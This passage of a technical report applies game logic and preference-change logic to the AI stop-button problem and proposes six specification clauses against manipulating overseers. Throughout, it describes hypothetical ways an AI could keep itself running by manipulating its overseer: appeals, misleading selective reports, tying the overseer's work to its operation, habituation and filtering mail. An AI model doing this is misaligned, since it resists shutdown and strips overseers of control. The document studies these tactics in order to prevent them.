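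A group C has the rational ability to ensure φ, written ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ʳᵃᵗφ, if it has a strategy that guarantees φ and in which no member's part is dominated. Each driver has the rational ability to avoid a collision at the next step, but not to get across eventually. The notion of rationality is deliberately minimal and does not require players to predict what the others will do.

Li and colleagues say that a game has stable preferences if the following holds for every player, every possible step from a state w to a state v, and all courses λ and λ′ that start at v:

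λ′ ≼_v λ if and only if wλ′ ≼_w wλ

Here wλ is the course that starts at w and continues as λ. So the players compare two futures in v the same way they compared them one step earlier. Economists call a similar property time consistency.

### The stop button with preferences added

The small game from the beginning of the report needs only a ranking for H in each state. (A can be indifferent between all courses.) As before, H can press in q0 or q1, which leads to q2, where A has stopped for good, and the game moves from q0 to q1 if A speaks while H waits. H's rankings are:

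- In q0, H prefers every course in which A eventually stops to every course in which A runs forever.
- In q1, H prefers every course in which A runs forever to every course in which it stops.

H makes no other distinctions. The step to q1 represents H accepting a radical upgrade, applied here to courses of events instead of worlds.

With X for "at the next step", the formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X stopped is true in both q0 and q1. Rational ability differs:

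1. In q0, pressing at once leads to a course in H's preferred group, so no other strategy can dominate it. The formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ʳᵃᵗX stopped is true.
2. In q1, a strategy of never pressing keeps A running forever. H strictly prefers this to any course in which H presses, now or later, and nothing A does can change the comparison. Never pressing therefore dominates pressing, and ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ʳᵃᵗX stopped is false.

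The stability condition fails only on the step from q0 to q1. Let λ be the course that stays in q1 forever and λ′ the course in which H presses in q1. In q1, H prefers λ to λ′, but in q0 H preferred q0λ′ to q0λ.

### Why every reachable state matters

Checking only q0 would miss the problem. Another undominated strategy in q0 is to wait one step, during which A may speak, and then press regardless. This guarantees a stop at the second step, and H in q0 does not mind the short delay. But if A speaks, H moves to q1 and no longer wants to press. The definition judges the whole strategy by H's preferences in q0, even though H would have to carry out the second step in q1.

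The specification therefore has to require "if A is running, then ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ʳᵃᵗX stopped" in the current state and in every state that the game can reach. If φ abbreviates this conditional, the full requirement is φ ∧ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩Gφ, where ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G means "in every later state, whatever anyone does". The separate φ covers the current state, which G, as Li and colleagues define it, leaves out.

This requirement is too strict, because it also fails when H has good reason not to press. Suppose an engineer joins the game as a third player and may repair A while H waits, which leads to q3. A may instead tie H's work to its own operation, which leads to q4. In q0, H ranks the possible long-term outcomes as follows:

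stopped, work lost ≺ running faulty ≺ stopped, work safe ≺ running sound

Pressing at once is still undominated in q0, because H cannot do better if the engineer never repairs A.

| State | How the game got there | H can stop A | H can rationally stop A | H ranks courses as in q0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | start | yes | yes | yes |
| q1 | H accepted the radical upgrade | yes | no | no |
| q3 | an engineer repaired A | yes | no | yes |
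| q4 | A attached a cost to stopping | yes | no | yes |

In q3, H has correctly learned that stopping A would be pointless. A specification that requires rational ability in q3 would therefore forbid the repair. Requiring rational ability only while A is faulty would solve this, but a sound moral argument that convinces H to let a faulty A run would still violate the specification.

The result for q4 is more useful. Plain ability can be used to detect pressure only if the specification lists the right losses, whereas with rational ability the losses come from H's own ranking. If H cared little about the work, pressing in q4 would be undominated and the specification would not be violated.

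The misleading selection does not fit this table, because the games have no plausibility order and the players always know which state they are in. A modeller could represent a false belief that A is sound only by making H rank courses as if A were sound. That would look like a change in H's preferences, although they have not changed. Li and colleagues plan to add knowledge and imperfect information, and may restrict the games to avoid the undecidability that partial information causes in alternating-time logic.

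### Able and willing, but not bound to press

H can also have the rational ability to stop A even when H will not press. If H comes to regard all courses as equally good, no strategy dominates any other, so H has the rational ability both to stop A and to keep it running. One could add the requirement ¬⟨⟨H⟩⟩ʳᵃᵗX running, meaning that no undominated strategy of H guarantees that A is still running at the next step. But this requirement is demanding, and the original H in q0 also fails it, because nothing in H's ranking counts against pressing a little later.

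A strategy counts as dominated only if it does worse against everything the other players could do. Suppose A gains an extra move in q1 that would destroy H's data, an outcome H considers worse than stopping. H is certain that A will never use this move, so H still waits. But pressing now would turn out better than waiting if A did use it, so pressing is no longer dominated and the formula becomes true again. By this measure, giving A a dangerous option has restored H's control. A specification that uses rational ability is therefore better at detecting a loss of control than at proving that H has control. Li and colleagues intend to study players who assume that the others are also minimally rational, which would rule out the extra move if A had reason never to make it.

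### What the translation into ordinary logic assumes

Before using a specification, a designer may want to know whether any game at all satisfies it. Logicians call this the satisfiability problem. Li and colleagues reduce it to the same problem for ordinary alternating-time logic. They introduce an atom for each player, meaning "this player is rational", and translate "C has the rational ability to keep φ true" as "C has the ability to keep φ true while all its members are rational". (The displayed definition of the joint atom covers all players, but the accompanying text mentions only the members of C, which is what the translation needs.)

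The translation makes formulas only moderately longer. Li and colleagues conclude that satisfiability for games with stable preferences is EXPTIME-complete, as it is for ordinary alternating-time logic. A procedure can therefore decide whether a formula is satisfiable in time exponential in the formula's length, and the problem is among the hardest that can be solved in exponential time.

Stability matters because the new atoms do not record whether a player is rational by earlier or by later preferences. Li and colleagues give a counterexample with one player and two states. In w0, the player most wants to go to w1 and remain there forever, but on reaching w1, the player most wants to go back. In w0 the player therefore has the rational ability to be in w1 from the next step onwards, but loses it on arrival. With ordinary ability, a player who can keep something true forever can take a step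 after which they can still do so. The translated formulas obey this law, so the translation fails for games like the stop button, where A's influence on H violates stability.

Stable preferences do not seem to be enough either. In another small game, which is not in the paper, H wants A to run and always has. In the first state, A either shuts itself down or carries on, and if it carries on, H can press or wait. The strategy "press if A carries on" guarantees that A eventually stops. It is undominated in the first state, because all of H's strategies have the same result if A shuts itself down. Once A has carried on, never pressing dominates pressing. H has then lost the rational ability to bring about an eventual stop, although H's preferences are stable and H never wanted to press.

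The translated formulas rule this out because they obey the laws of ordinary ability. The game therefore appears to be a counterexample to the theorem for two or more players, and the exponential upper bound would need another proof. A natural repair is to count a strategy as rational only if it stays undominated in every state it may lead to. In the stop-button game, this would also exclude the plan to hear A out and then press.

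### What remains when preferences can change

Li and colleagues also study a smaller logic whose formulas cover only one step ahead at a time. It does not require stable preferences, because whether a move is rational now does not depend on what the player will want later. Its satisfiability problem is PSPACE-complete, so it can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the formula, though this may take exponential time. The logic also has a complete set of axioms, including one on which rational ability implies ability.

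With rational ability, something could happen at the next step even though all the players together can't bring it about, which is ordinarily impossible. In q1, A could stop at the next step, but H and A together have no rational strategy for this because H's part would be dominated.

The one-step logic can express the condition "if A is running, then ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ʳᵃᵗX stopped". It can't express that the condition holds in every reachable state, but a designer can require it for any fixed number of steps by nesting ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X. Such a bound may be enough for a system that resets every evening, but the formula becomes very long for a system that works with the same overseer for years.

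An organisation that already has a model of its overseers faces an easier problem, model checking, which means deciding whether a formula is true in a given game. Li and colleagues solve it for short-sighted preferences, where players are indifferent between courses of play that share the same next state. The problem is then P-complete, so a procedure can solve it in time polynomial in the size of the game. The procedure only has to compare single moves, whereas with far-sighted preferences it would have to compare exponentially many strategies.

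The stop-button game can be made short-sighted without changing the results, by having H rank q2 above q0 and q1 while in q0, and q1 above q2 while in q1. Short-sighted preferences ignore delayed effects that do not show in the next state. A player whose preferences are both short-sighted and stable is indifferent between all courses from the next state on, so a short-sighted overseer who still cares what happens after the first step violates the stability condition even if nobody has influenced them.

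Another approach keeps far-sighted preferences but limits how many distinctions they make. In *On Qualitative Preference in Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Strategy Contexts*, Guelev (2026) considers players whose preferences sort all courses into finitely many classes, each describable by a formula about a single course. H's two groups, "A eventually stops" and "A runs forever", meet this condition. Guelev shows how to translate statements about such preferences into an existing logic, but doesn't claim that this is the fastest method. Each player has one ranking for the whole game, so a modeller might have to treat H before and after the appeal as two players.

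Satisfiability for the full logic without stable preferences remains open, as does a complete set of axioms.

### Searching for a message that works

An auditor can use reduction axioms to answer the question "Will H still want to stop A after this message?" by translating it into one about H's present ranking. If A has a finite list of possible messages, the auditor can check them one by one. It is harder to determine whether any message at all would make H no longer want to stop A.

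The four worlds of the stop-button example form sixteen sets, so there are sixteen possible suggestions ♯φ about plain facts. If H believes that A is faulty, the four suggestions whose φ is true in the running-faulty world and false in the stopped-faulty world remove H's wish to stop A. The number of suggestions rises to 256 with three atoms, 65,536 with four and over four billion with five. No search is needed, though, because "Do not stop it" always works on an H who accepts every suggestion. The question is informative only if the messages are limited in some way, such as by a requirement that they be true, a penalty for sending them, or a condition for H's acceptance.

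Arbitrary announcement logic adds an operator for "after some true announcement". Because it requires announcements to be true, it is closer to the misleading selection than to the bare appeal. French and van Ditmarsch proved in 2008 that satisfiability in this logic is undecidable when there are several agents. No general procedure can therefore determine whether a specification in the language is consistent, though one can still check whether it holds in a given finite model. The result concerns knowledge, not preference, so it applies to H's wishes only by analogy.

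Sabotage modal logic has an operator meaning "after the removal of some arrow". Löding and Rohde showed that satisfiability is also undecidable for this logic, while model checking is PSPACE-complete. The operator only partly resembles ♯φ, because sabotage deletes any single arrow, while a suggestion can delete several at once but only those that φ picks out.

Two recent papers study richer changes to a model. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces LAMB, which extends alternating-time logic with operations that change an atom in a named state, redirect a transition or add a state. *On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann, 2026) describes games on a graph in which a traveller moves along the edges while a "demon" removes edges and an "angel" adds them, each within a budget per step.

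The table gives their results for model checking. A problem is in NP if one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and in EXPSPACE if exponential memory is enough to solve it.

| Question about a given model | Source | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Is φ true after these particular changes? | Galimullin and colleagues | P-complete |
| Do some changes of limited total size make φ true? | Galimullin and colleagues | NP-complete |
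| Is φ true whichever of several listed changes occur? | Galimullin and colleagues | PSPACE-complete |
| Can the demon alone, or the angel alone, ensure φ? | Catta and colleagues | PSPACE-complete |
| With both at work, who can ensure φ at the next step? | Catta and colleagues | PSPACE-complete |
| With both at work, who can ensure φ in the long run? | Catta and colleagues | in EXPSPACE |

LAMB comes closer to the question about messages because its atoms can represent preferences. In an election example, Galimullin and colleagues use atoms to represent which of two candidates a voter prefers. An auditor could write H's ranking in this way and ask whether a limited number of changes would end H's wish to stop A. The problem is hard because many small changes may have to fit together. The hardness proof uses a model with only one state, where finding the right atoms to change amounts to solving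 an arbitrary problem in propositional logic.

But the changes in LAMB are not preference upgrades. They can make H prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, and the logic does not explain why H would accept the changes.

Galimullin and colleagues also prove that changes to atoms add no expressive power to the version of their logic that has names for states. One can translate a formula with such changes into one without them, as reduction axioms do for suggestions, though the new formula may be exponentially longer. Redirecting transitions does add expressive power. In this setting, changes to what H wants can therefore be reduced to statements about the original model, but changes to what H's moves achieve may not be reducible in this way.

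The graph games are only an analogy for preference change. Their edges are moves that the traveller can make, and the demon must leave at least one way out of every state, while the arrows in H's ranking are comparisons and must remain transitive. Even so, lasting changes in an overseer may well be harder to analyse than temporary ones, for a reason similar to the one in the games. In an earlier logic, the demon's removals last for a single step, and model checking takes polynomial time. When the removals are permanent, the procedure must also track how the graph has changed, and the problem becomes PSPACE-complete.

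If edges can only disappear, the graph can change at most as many times as it has edges, but if they can also return, the game may pass through exponentially many graphs. Similarly, H's original ranking has seven arrows between different worlds, so a conversation of only suggestions can change it at most seven times. Radical upgrades also add arrows, so a conversation that includes them can keep changing the ranking indefinitely.

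All these figures depend on the size of a model that lists every state. De Lima, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes*, calculate that a card game in which four players each hold five of fifty cards requires about 5.5 × 10²³ states. They instead store each agent's explicit beliefs and compute from these which states the agent finds attractive. Their model-checking algorithm needs only polynomial memory. But this approach makes influence harder to analyse, because in their framework an agent is attracted to whatever they believe to be rewarding. A bare appeal could then succeed only by changing H's beliefs about what is rewarding, and the model would no longer separate direct preference change from belief-driven change.

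## Preference changes that a control specification can forbid

Early work on stopping AI systems already included the requirement that a system not manipulate the people who can stop it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have incentives by default to resist one. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four requirements. A corrigible system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

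Only the requirement about manipulation and deception concerns what the programmers believe and want, and it does not define manipulation. The six clauses below are candidates for a more exact requirement. Some adapt published proposals, but their application to the stop button is new.

### Obeying a request and preventing one

If A reliably stops when asked, a clause about H's preferences might seem unnecessary. Thorstad's criticism of a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley makes this idea more attractive. In the theorem, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or press the button itself. One of the six assumptions, "Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation", is that the agent cares only about what follows, not which of these it did. Given the assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without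 a press to what it expects after one.

Thorstad objects that this indifference becomes implausible once people can ask the agent to shut down. Their request is evidence that continuing may be disastrous, and an agent that cares about human preferences will not be indifferent between defying a request and complying with it. Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat what it has found but drops it when told to. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train agents to dislike manipulating the button. Thorstad answers that agents need this training only if they are otherwise disposed to resist requests and cause catastrophes.

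This may be a good objection to the theorem, but it assumes that H has made a request. In most of the test cases, A acts before H would make one, and H never does. A system that would obey every request can still win H over beforehand, and a system that cares about satisfying H's preferences may find them easier to satisfy once they have changed. Thorstad's own version of the shutdown problem keeps a separate condition that the agent not try to prevent shutdown requests, and changing what H wants is one way to prevent them.

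### Clause 1: fixed order

The simplest clause forbids any step in which A causes a change in how H ranks complete courses of events. It is the stable-preferences condition, restricted to H and to changes that A causes. A causes a change if a different move by A would have left H's ranking as it was, given the same moves by everyone else. In the small stop-button game, A causes the change by speaking, because H's ranking would have stayed the same if A had kept silent.

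This test of causation fails if two systems make the same appeal at once and either appeal would have been enough. Neither appeal was necessary for the change, so the clause has to treat the two systems as a group. The test also fails if every action available to A would change H's ranking, in which case the responsibility lies with whoever put A in that position.

To check the clause, an auditor needs H's ranking of fully described situations before and after the step, and an estimate of what would have happened without A's move. For a group of overseers, the auditor can get this estimate through random assignment.

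The clause forbids A from presenting a sound moral argument that would change H's ranking, and from helping H overcome an unwanted phobia. A defender can reply that the clause restricts only A, so H can still hear the argument from a colleague and get help with the phobia from a therapist. This reply is fairly convincing for decisions about stopping A, where A is an interested party, but less so for the rest of H's life, where A may be the best teacher available.

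### Clause 2: true information only

The second clause concerns lifted preferences, such as the wish to stop A. As before, Ps means that H prefers stopping to running, and [∗φ] means "after H learns φ". Let [m] mean "after A's message", including everything the message does to H. A first version of the clause is

Ps ∧ [m]¬Ps → φ ∧ [∗φ]¬Ps

where φ is the factual content of the message. If the message ends H's wish to stop A, then its content must be true and must account for the change by itself. The bare appeal violates this, because it has no content that could account for the change.

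A's misleading report still satisfies this condition, because A truthfully reports that it passed the test. We can exclude this case by adding [∗T]¬Ps to the right-hand side, where T is the whole truth about A's condition. Since learning T would restore H's wish to stop A, the stronger version forbids the misleading report. To check this, an auditor needs a log of A's messages, H's preference and plausibility orders from before those messages, and a source for T other than A.

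An A that was honest but did not know T can still violate the stronger clause. This is not unfair to A, because a control specification gives the necessary conditions for H to be in control and does not assign blame. An overseer who has drawn the wrong conclusion about a fault is not in control of it.

The cost case is a more serious problem, because A brought about the facts it reports, and even a fully informed H would have reason to leave A running. One could exclude such facts, but then A could not repair its own fault and report the repair. It seems better to leave the clause as it is and add a separate requirement that H can stop A without losing the work.

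### Clause 3: non-interference

If H's ranking changes during a month of work with A, we cannot tell from that month's events alone whether it would have changed anyway. We have to compare them with a course of events in which A behaved differently.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give a general account of requirements that depend on such comparisons. A trace property, such as "A never runs for more than a day while faulty", is a set of runs, so each run satisfies or violates it separately. A hyperproperty is a set of trace properties, so whether a system has it can depend on how the system's runs relate to one another. Clarkson and Schneider show that hyperproperties can express security policies that trace properties cannot, such as limits on the flow of information. One such policy is non-interference, which requires that nothing a public user sees depends on what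 a secret user does. In the oversight version, A replaces the secret user, and H's ranking replaces what the public user sees.

Standard temporal logics refer to a single path at a time. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, add quantifiers over several paths at once. Let r mean "H ranks a stopped faulty system above a running faulty one", and let e stand for events outside the control of both A and H. In this notation the clause is

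∀π ∀π′ (G(e_π ↔ e_π′) → G(r_π ↔ r_π′))

where G means "at every step". Any two runs with the same outside events must agree on r throughout. (A full version would have one such condition for each outside event and each comparison in H's ranking.)

Only the ranking by which H judges A's behaviour should be independent of that behaviour. The clause would be absurd if r stood for H's wish to stop A, because H ought to want to stop A when A starts to behave badly.

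Unlike the fixed-order clause, non-interference covers cases where A prevents H's ranking from changing. Suppose A sorts H's mail and withholds a colleague's letter, whose argument would have made H stricter about faults. H's ranking stays the same, so no step violates the fixed-order clause. But the ranking would have changed if A had delivered the letter, so the two runs differ on r even though the colleague wrote the same letter in both.

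The formula does not properly account for H's own choices, because H may change their mind by reading a book in one run and not in the other. Comparing only runs in which H makes the same moves would excuse A whenever its influence also affected what H did. The comparison must hold H's strategy fixed, meaning how H would respond to whatever A does, but the formula quantifies over runs and does not include strategies. Security researchers have faced a similar problem. *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions* describes nondeducibility on strategies, which requires that the public user learn nothing about the secret user's strategy.

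That paper also reports that many security properties have the form "for every pair of runs, there is a run that meets certain conditions". Such a clause could require, for any two runs, a third that combines A's behaviour from one with H's ranking from the other. This would be too weak for oversight, because an appeal that succeeds 99 times in 100 could pass on the strength of a run in which it fails. The clause is also fragile. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* points out that a secure system can become insecure when developers refine it, which here means narrowing its set of possible runs. An update that merely made A more consistent could violate the clause by removing the only run in which the appeal fails. The formula with two universal quantifiers does not have this problem, since removing runs cannot create a new pair that disagrees.

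It is harder to decide which runs the model should include. If it includes every run that A could produce, the clause fails for any overseer who is open to influence, even if A never influences them. If it includes only the runs that A's program actually produces, a program that always makes the same successful appeal may pass, because H is persuaded in every run and there is no run without the appeal for comparison.

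The best reply uses a definition from Carroll and colleagues (2024), which compares a system's actual policy with an inaction policy that always does nothing. The system influences a person if the two policies lead to different probabilities for how the person's reward function evolves over time. This definition gives the clause a definite comparison and allows for chance. An auditor could approximate it by comparing overseers who work with A to similar people who do not.

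### Clause 4: closeness to a baseline

Exact equality with a baseline is hard to achieve, so a specification might require only that H's preferences stay close to it. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues made such a proposal for recommender systems. They first trained a model on records of what users saw and chose, in order to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They then compared the predicted preferences with a set of "safe" ones. A clause based on this comparison would be

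E[D(u, u_safe)] ≤ δ

where u is the course of the person's preferences under the system, u_safe is a safe course and δ is a limit. The measure D takes the items the person chose under the system and adds up how much more they are worth by the preferences in u than by those in u_safe.

Carroll and colleagues treated two courses that a person's preferences could take as safe. In the first, the person keeps their initial preferences. In the second, their preferences shift "naturally", ideally as they would if the person could see all the content directly and had full control over how their preferences developed. Since nobody can observe such a person, the researchers instead used the shifts that occur under a recommender that shows random items.

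They tested the method on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 by the users' preferences at the time, but −0.08 by their initial preferences and −1.09 by their natural ones. Adding a penalty for unsafe shifts lowered the first score, which measures engagement, by about 30% to 5.28, but raised the other two to 6.21 and 4.57. The penalty also worked when the recommender trained on the learned model of users instead of the simulated users.

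The measure can be negative. For the penalised recommender it is −0.93 relative to initial preferences, which would satisfy any positive limit however far the users' preferences had moved. It also depends only on items that people chose, so it would not register a change in H's attitude to a fault that has not yet occurred. Carroll and colleagues use "preferences" for whatever explains a person's choices at the moment, so if applied to H, the measure would also respond to new beliefs and new drawbacks to H's options.

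Choosing a baseline is harder. A random recommender is a reasonable stand-in for having no recommender, but a system that gives its overseer random replies is not a useful baseline. One could compare H with overseers who only read A's logs, or with overseers whose version of A only answers factual questions. These groups might develop differently, and the formula does not specify which one to use.

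In 2024, Carroll and colleagues themselves criticised this approach. Judging a system by people's natural preferences means giving up on helping them improve beyond those preferences. It also does not keep their actual preferences close to the natural ones, as the case of Derek, the would-be poet, shows. Adding closeness as a constraint usually leaves inaction as the only permitted option. Kanwal and Tran's later proposal, which sets a budget for departures from a baseline, is less strict but still needs that baseline.

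The clause is easier to defend if it triggers an investigation instead of a ban. The 2022 paper recommended that designers flag large departures from safe shifts for further investigation, and it conceded that the method would penalise some harmless recommenders. Investigating a harmless recommender does much less damage than forbidding it.

### Clause 5: no incentive

A specification could instead allow A to change H's preferences, as long as A has nothing to gain from doing so. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, show how to train for this. They call part of a system's environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. People's preferences are their main example. They call the rest "robust".

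The definition of an incentive uses a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what affects what, with special nodes for the system's actions and rewards. The system can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows leads from an action through that variable to a reward. The clause therefore requires that the diagram for A's training objective contain no path from A's actions through H's preferences to A's reward.

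Such a path usually exists in the real world. Farquhar and colleagues remove it from the objective by scoring each action a as U(a, Z_d), where Z_d is the delicate part as it would have developed after some default action d.

Suppose A earns 10 points if it runs tomorrow, an appeal to H loses A 1 point, and H will press the button unless A appeals. Ordinary training favours the appeal, which earns 9 points, over silence, which earns 0. With silence as the default, the path-specific objective scores both options as if H's ranking were what it would be after silence, so H presses the button in both calculations. The appeal now scores −1 and silence 0, so A stays silent.

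A system trained this way can still respond to changes it did not seek. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10 points, while the long way earns 1. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate takes the long way, but if the person falls in without the agent causing it, the agent takes the short path. Similarly, A would keep running if H changed their mind for reasons unrelated to A.

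An auditor can check this clause by examining A's objective and the causal diagram, without waiting for H to change. However, Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot identify the required effects beyond a single step. Designers can compute them in a simulation, but they need a model of how H develops. They also have to decide what counts as delicate, which is partly an ethical decision. If only H's preference order is delicate, A may still gain by misleading H. If H's beliefs are delicate too, A no longer gains by informing H's decision, so the designers have to reward accurate reports separately.

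A system with no incentive to change people's preferences can still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated recommender system, where it reduced the drift in users' preferences without meaningful harm to accuracy. Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that influence the system has no incentive to exert is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable because people face influences in many directions. An overseer who spends every working day with one system faces fewer such influences.

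Still, removing the incentive to influence H seems worthwhile. A system with that incentive will tend to find whatever works best, including methods that nobody is monitoring. Side effects do not adapt to avoid detection, so surveys and drills that would miss a deliberate campaign may be good enough to catch unintended drift.

Designers could also try to remove the incentive by training A to plan only a short way ahead. A would then have no reason to spend months softening H's attitude, but it could still have a reason to appeal to H just before H presses. Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude that no choice of horizon is sure to remove all such incentives. A long horizon can reward slow influence, and a short one leaves out harm that appears later, as when clickbait attracts clicks but eventually loses readers' trust.

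Another method makes A indifferent to how long it runs. Thorstad discusses a proposal by Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. An A with such preferences would not try to run longer by any means, whether through H's ranking, H's beliefs or a cost. In small grid games, the trained agents came close to having these preferences.

Thorstad argues that an agent loses a lot of reward by having no preference about how long it runs. In his example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, and only the longer game leaves time to collect both coins. An agent with no preference about length chooses at random between the two lengths, and its loss grows without limit as the longer game offers more coins. Thorstad calls such losses a "safety tax", and doubts that the evidence for resistance to shutdown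 justifies this one. Under the path-specific objective, A also gives up some reward, but only what it would have gained by changing H's preferences.

### Clause 6: protected wants

The clauses so far treat H's taste in music the same way as H's readiness to stop a faulty system. The last clause protects only what H wants about stopping, correcting and inspecting A. It has a precedent in corrigibility, which Nayebi (2026) describes as a more neutral target than specifying all of human value. Formally, it applies the fixed-order clause only to a list L of pairs of courses, so no step that A causes may change which member of a listed pair H ranks higher.

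Which preference changes the specification forbids depends on which pairs L contains. Suppose the two courses in each pair differ only in whether H stops A. Stopping A normally ends its service, so the course with the stop has to include a backup that provides the same service. A could then persuade H that the service matters more than anything else. H would still prefer to stop a faulty A when there is a backup, so no comparison on L would change, but H would leave a faulty A running when there is no backup.

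If the pairs instead include the ordinary consequences of stopping, such as an interruption of service, the clause covers this change. But it is then broader than it first appears, because it also restricts A's influence on any value that bears on those consequences, including H's concern for patients.

The broader list seems preferable, and it can still be short. Twelve described faults with three responses each give 36 comparisons, which an organisation can put to its overseers periodically. By comparison, a full ranking of the worlds for ten atoms involves 523,776 pairs. The list would also leave A free to change H's tastes in matters unrelated to oversight.

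The protected-wants clause protects H from influence both toward and against shutdown. Soares and colleagues worried that a system that wants to be shut down would have an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) replies that this problem is not so serious, and that such a system would press its own off-button if it had access to one. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because it may be good for a system to encourage them when its actions would lead to catastrophe. The clause allows A to do this by telling H about the danger, which changes H's beliefs but not the listed comparisons.

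### Verdicts on the six test cases

The table uses the version of each clause that best answers the objections to it, with a fixed vocabulary of checkable facts. For the baseline clause, it assumes a measure based on H's choices and a limit low enough that a reversal of H's decision exceeds it.

| Clause | True report | Misleading selection | Bare appeal | Cost | Moral argument | Habituation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
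| 1. Fixed order | permits | permits | forbids | permits | forbids | forbids |
| 2. True information only | permits | forbids | forbids | permits | forbids | forbids |
| 3. Non-interference | permits | permits | forbids | permits | forbids | forbids |
| 4. Closeness to a baseline | cannot tell | forbids | forbids | forbids | cannot tell | forbids |
| 5. No incentive | permits | permits | forbids | permits | cannot tell | permits |
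| 6. Protected wants | permits | permits | forbids | permits | forbids | forbids |

The moral argument is the most disputed case. Its conclusion can't be stated in the vocabulary of checkable facts, so clauses 1, 2, 3 and 6 count H's change of mind as one made without new information. Someone who thinks H has learned a moral truth would say that all four clauses should permit it. Whether the baseline clause permits it depends on whether H would have met the argument without A. It is also uncertain whether the baseline clause permits the change caused by the true report, because H might have heard about the repair from the engineer. The baseline clause would also permit habituation if overseers in the comparison group grow used to faults just as quickly.

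The no-incentive clause "forbids" an act in the sense that an A that is optimal for its objective has no reason to do it. The bare appeal benefits A only by changing H's ranking, but A might present the moral argument because H asked for relevant considerations and A's training rewards good answers. The misleading selection works through H's beliefs and the cost through H's losses, and this version treats neither as delicate.

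Of the clauses that clearly permit the true report, the true-information clause forbids the most, but it has a gap that the six cases do not reveal. Suppose A makes its appeal while A is sound and H already wants it to run. If H accepts the appeal as ⇑¬s, H's wish does not change, so the appeal does not violate the clause. When a fault appears later, H learns about it and still lets A run. The appeal does violate the protected-wants clause as soon as H accepts it, because H would then answer differently if asked about a faulty system. Conversely, the true-information clause forbids the misleading selection, which the protected-wants clause permits.

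Neither of them covers the work H would lose by stopping A. The baseline clause does, but the requirement that H can stop A without losing that work is easier to check and does not cast doubt on honest reports. If A filters what H reads, the specification needs non-interference or, more simply, a rule that A may not control H's other sources of information.

The no-incentive clause is the weakest in the table, but it also helps the other clauses, which the table does not show. If A's reward depended on H's answers to the 36 comparisons, A would have an incentive to influence the answers, for example by reminding H of what they said last time. The organisation should therefore use the answers only for audits, not to train A. A path-specific objective also reduces A's incentive to interfere with what the audits measure.

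This combination permits the true report and forbids the misleading selection, the bare appeal, the cost and habituation. It also forbids A from using a sound moral argument to change H's mind about stopping A. An organisation that adopts this combination should make sure that someone other than A can present the argument, and can do so in time if H is about to stop a system that patients depend on.
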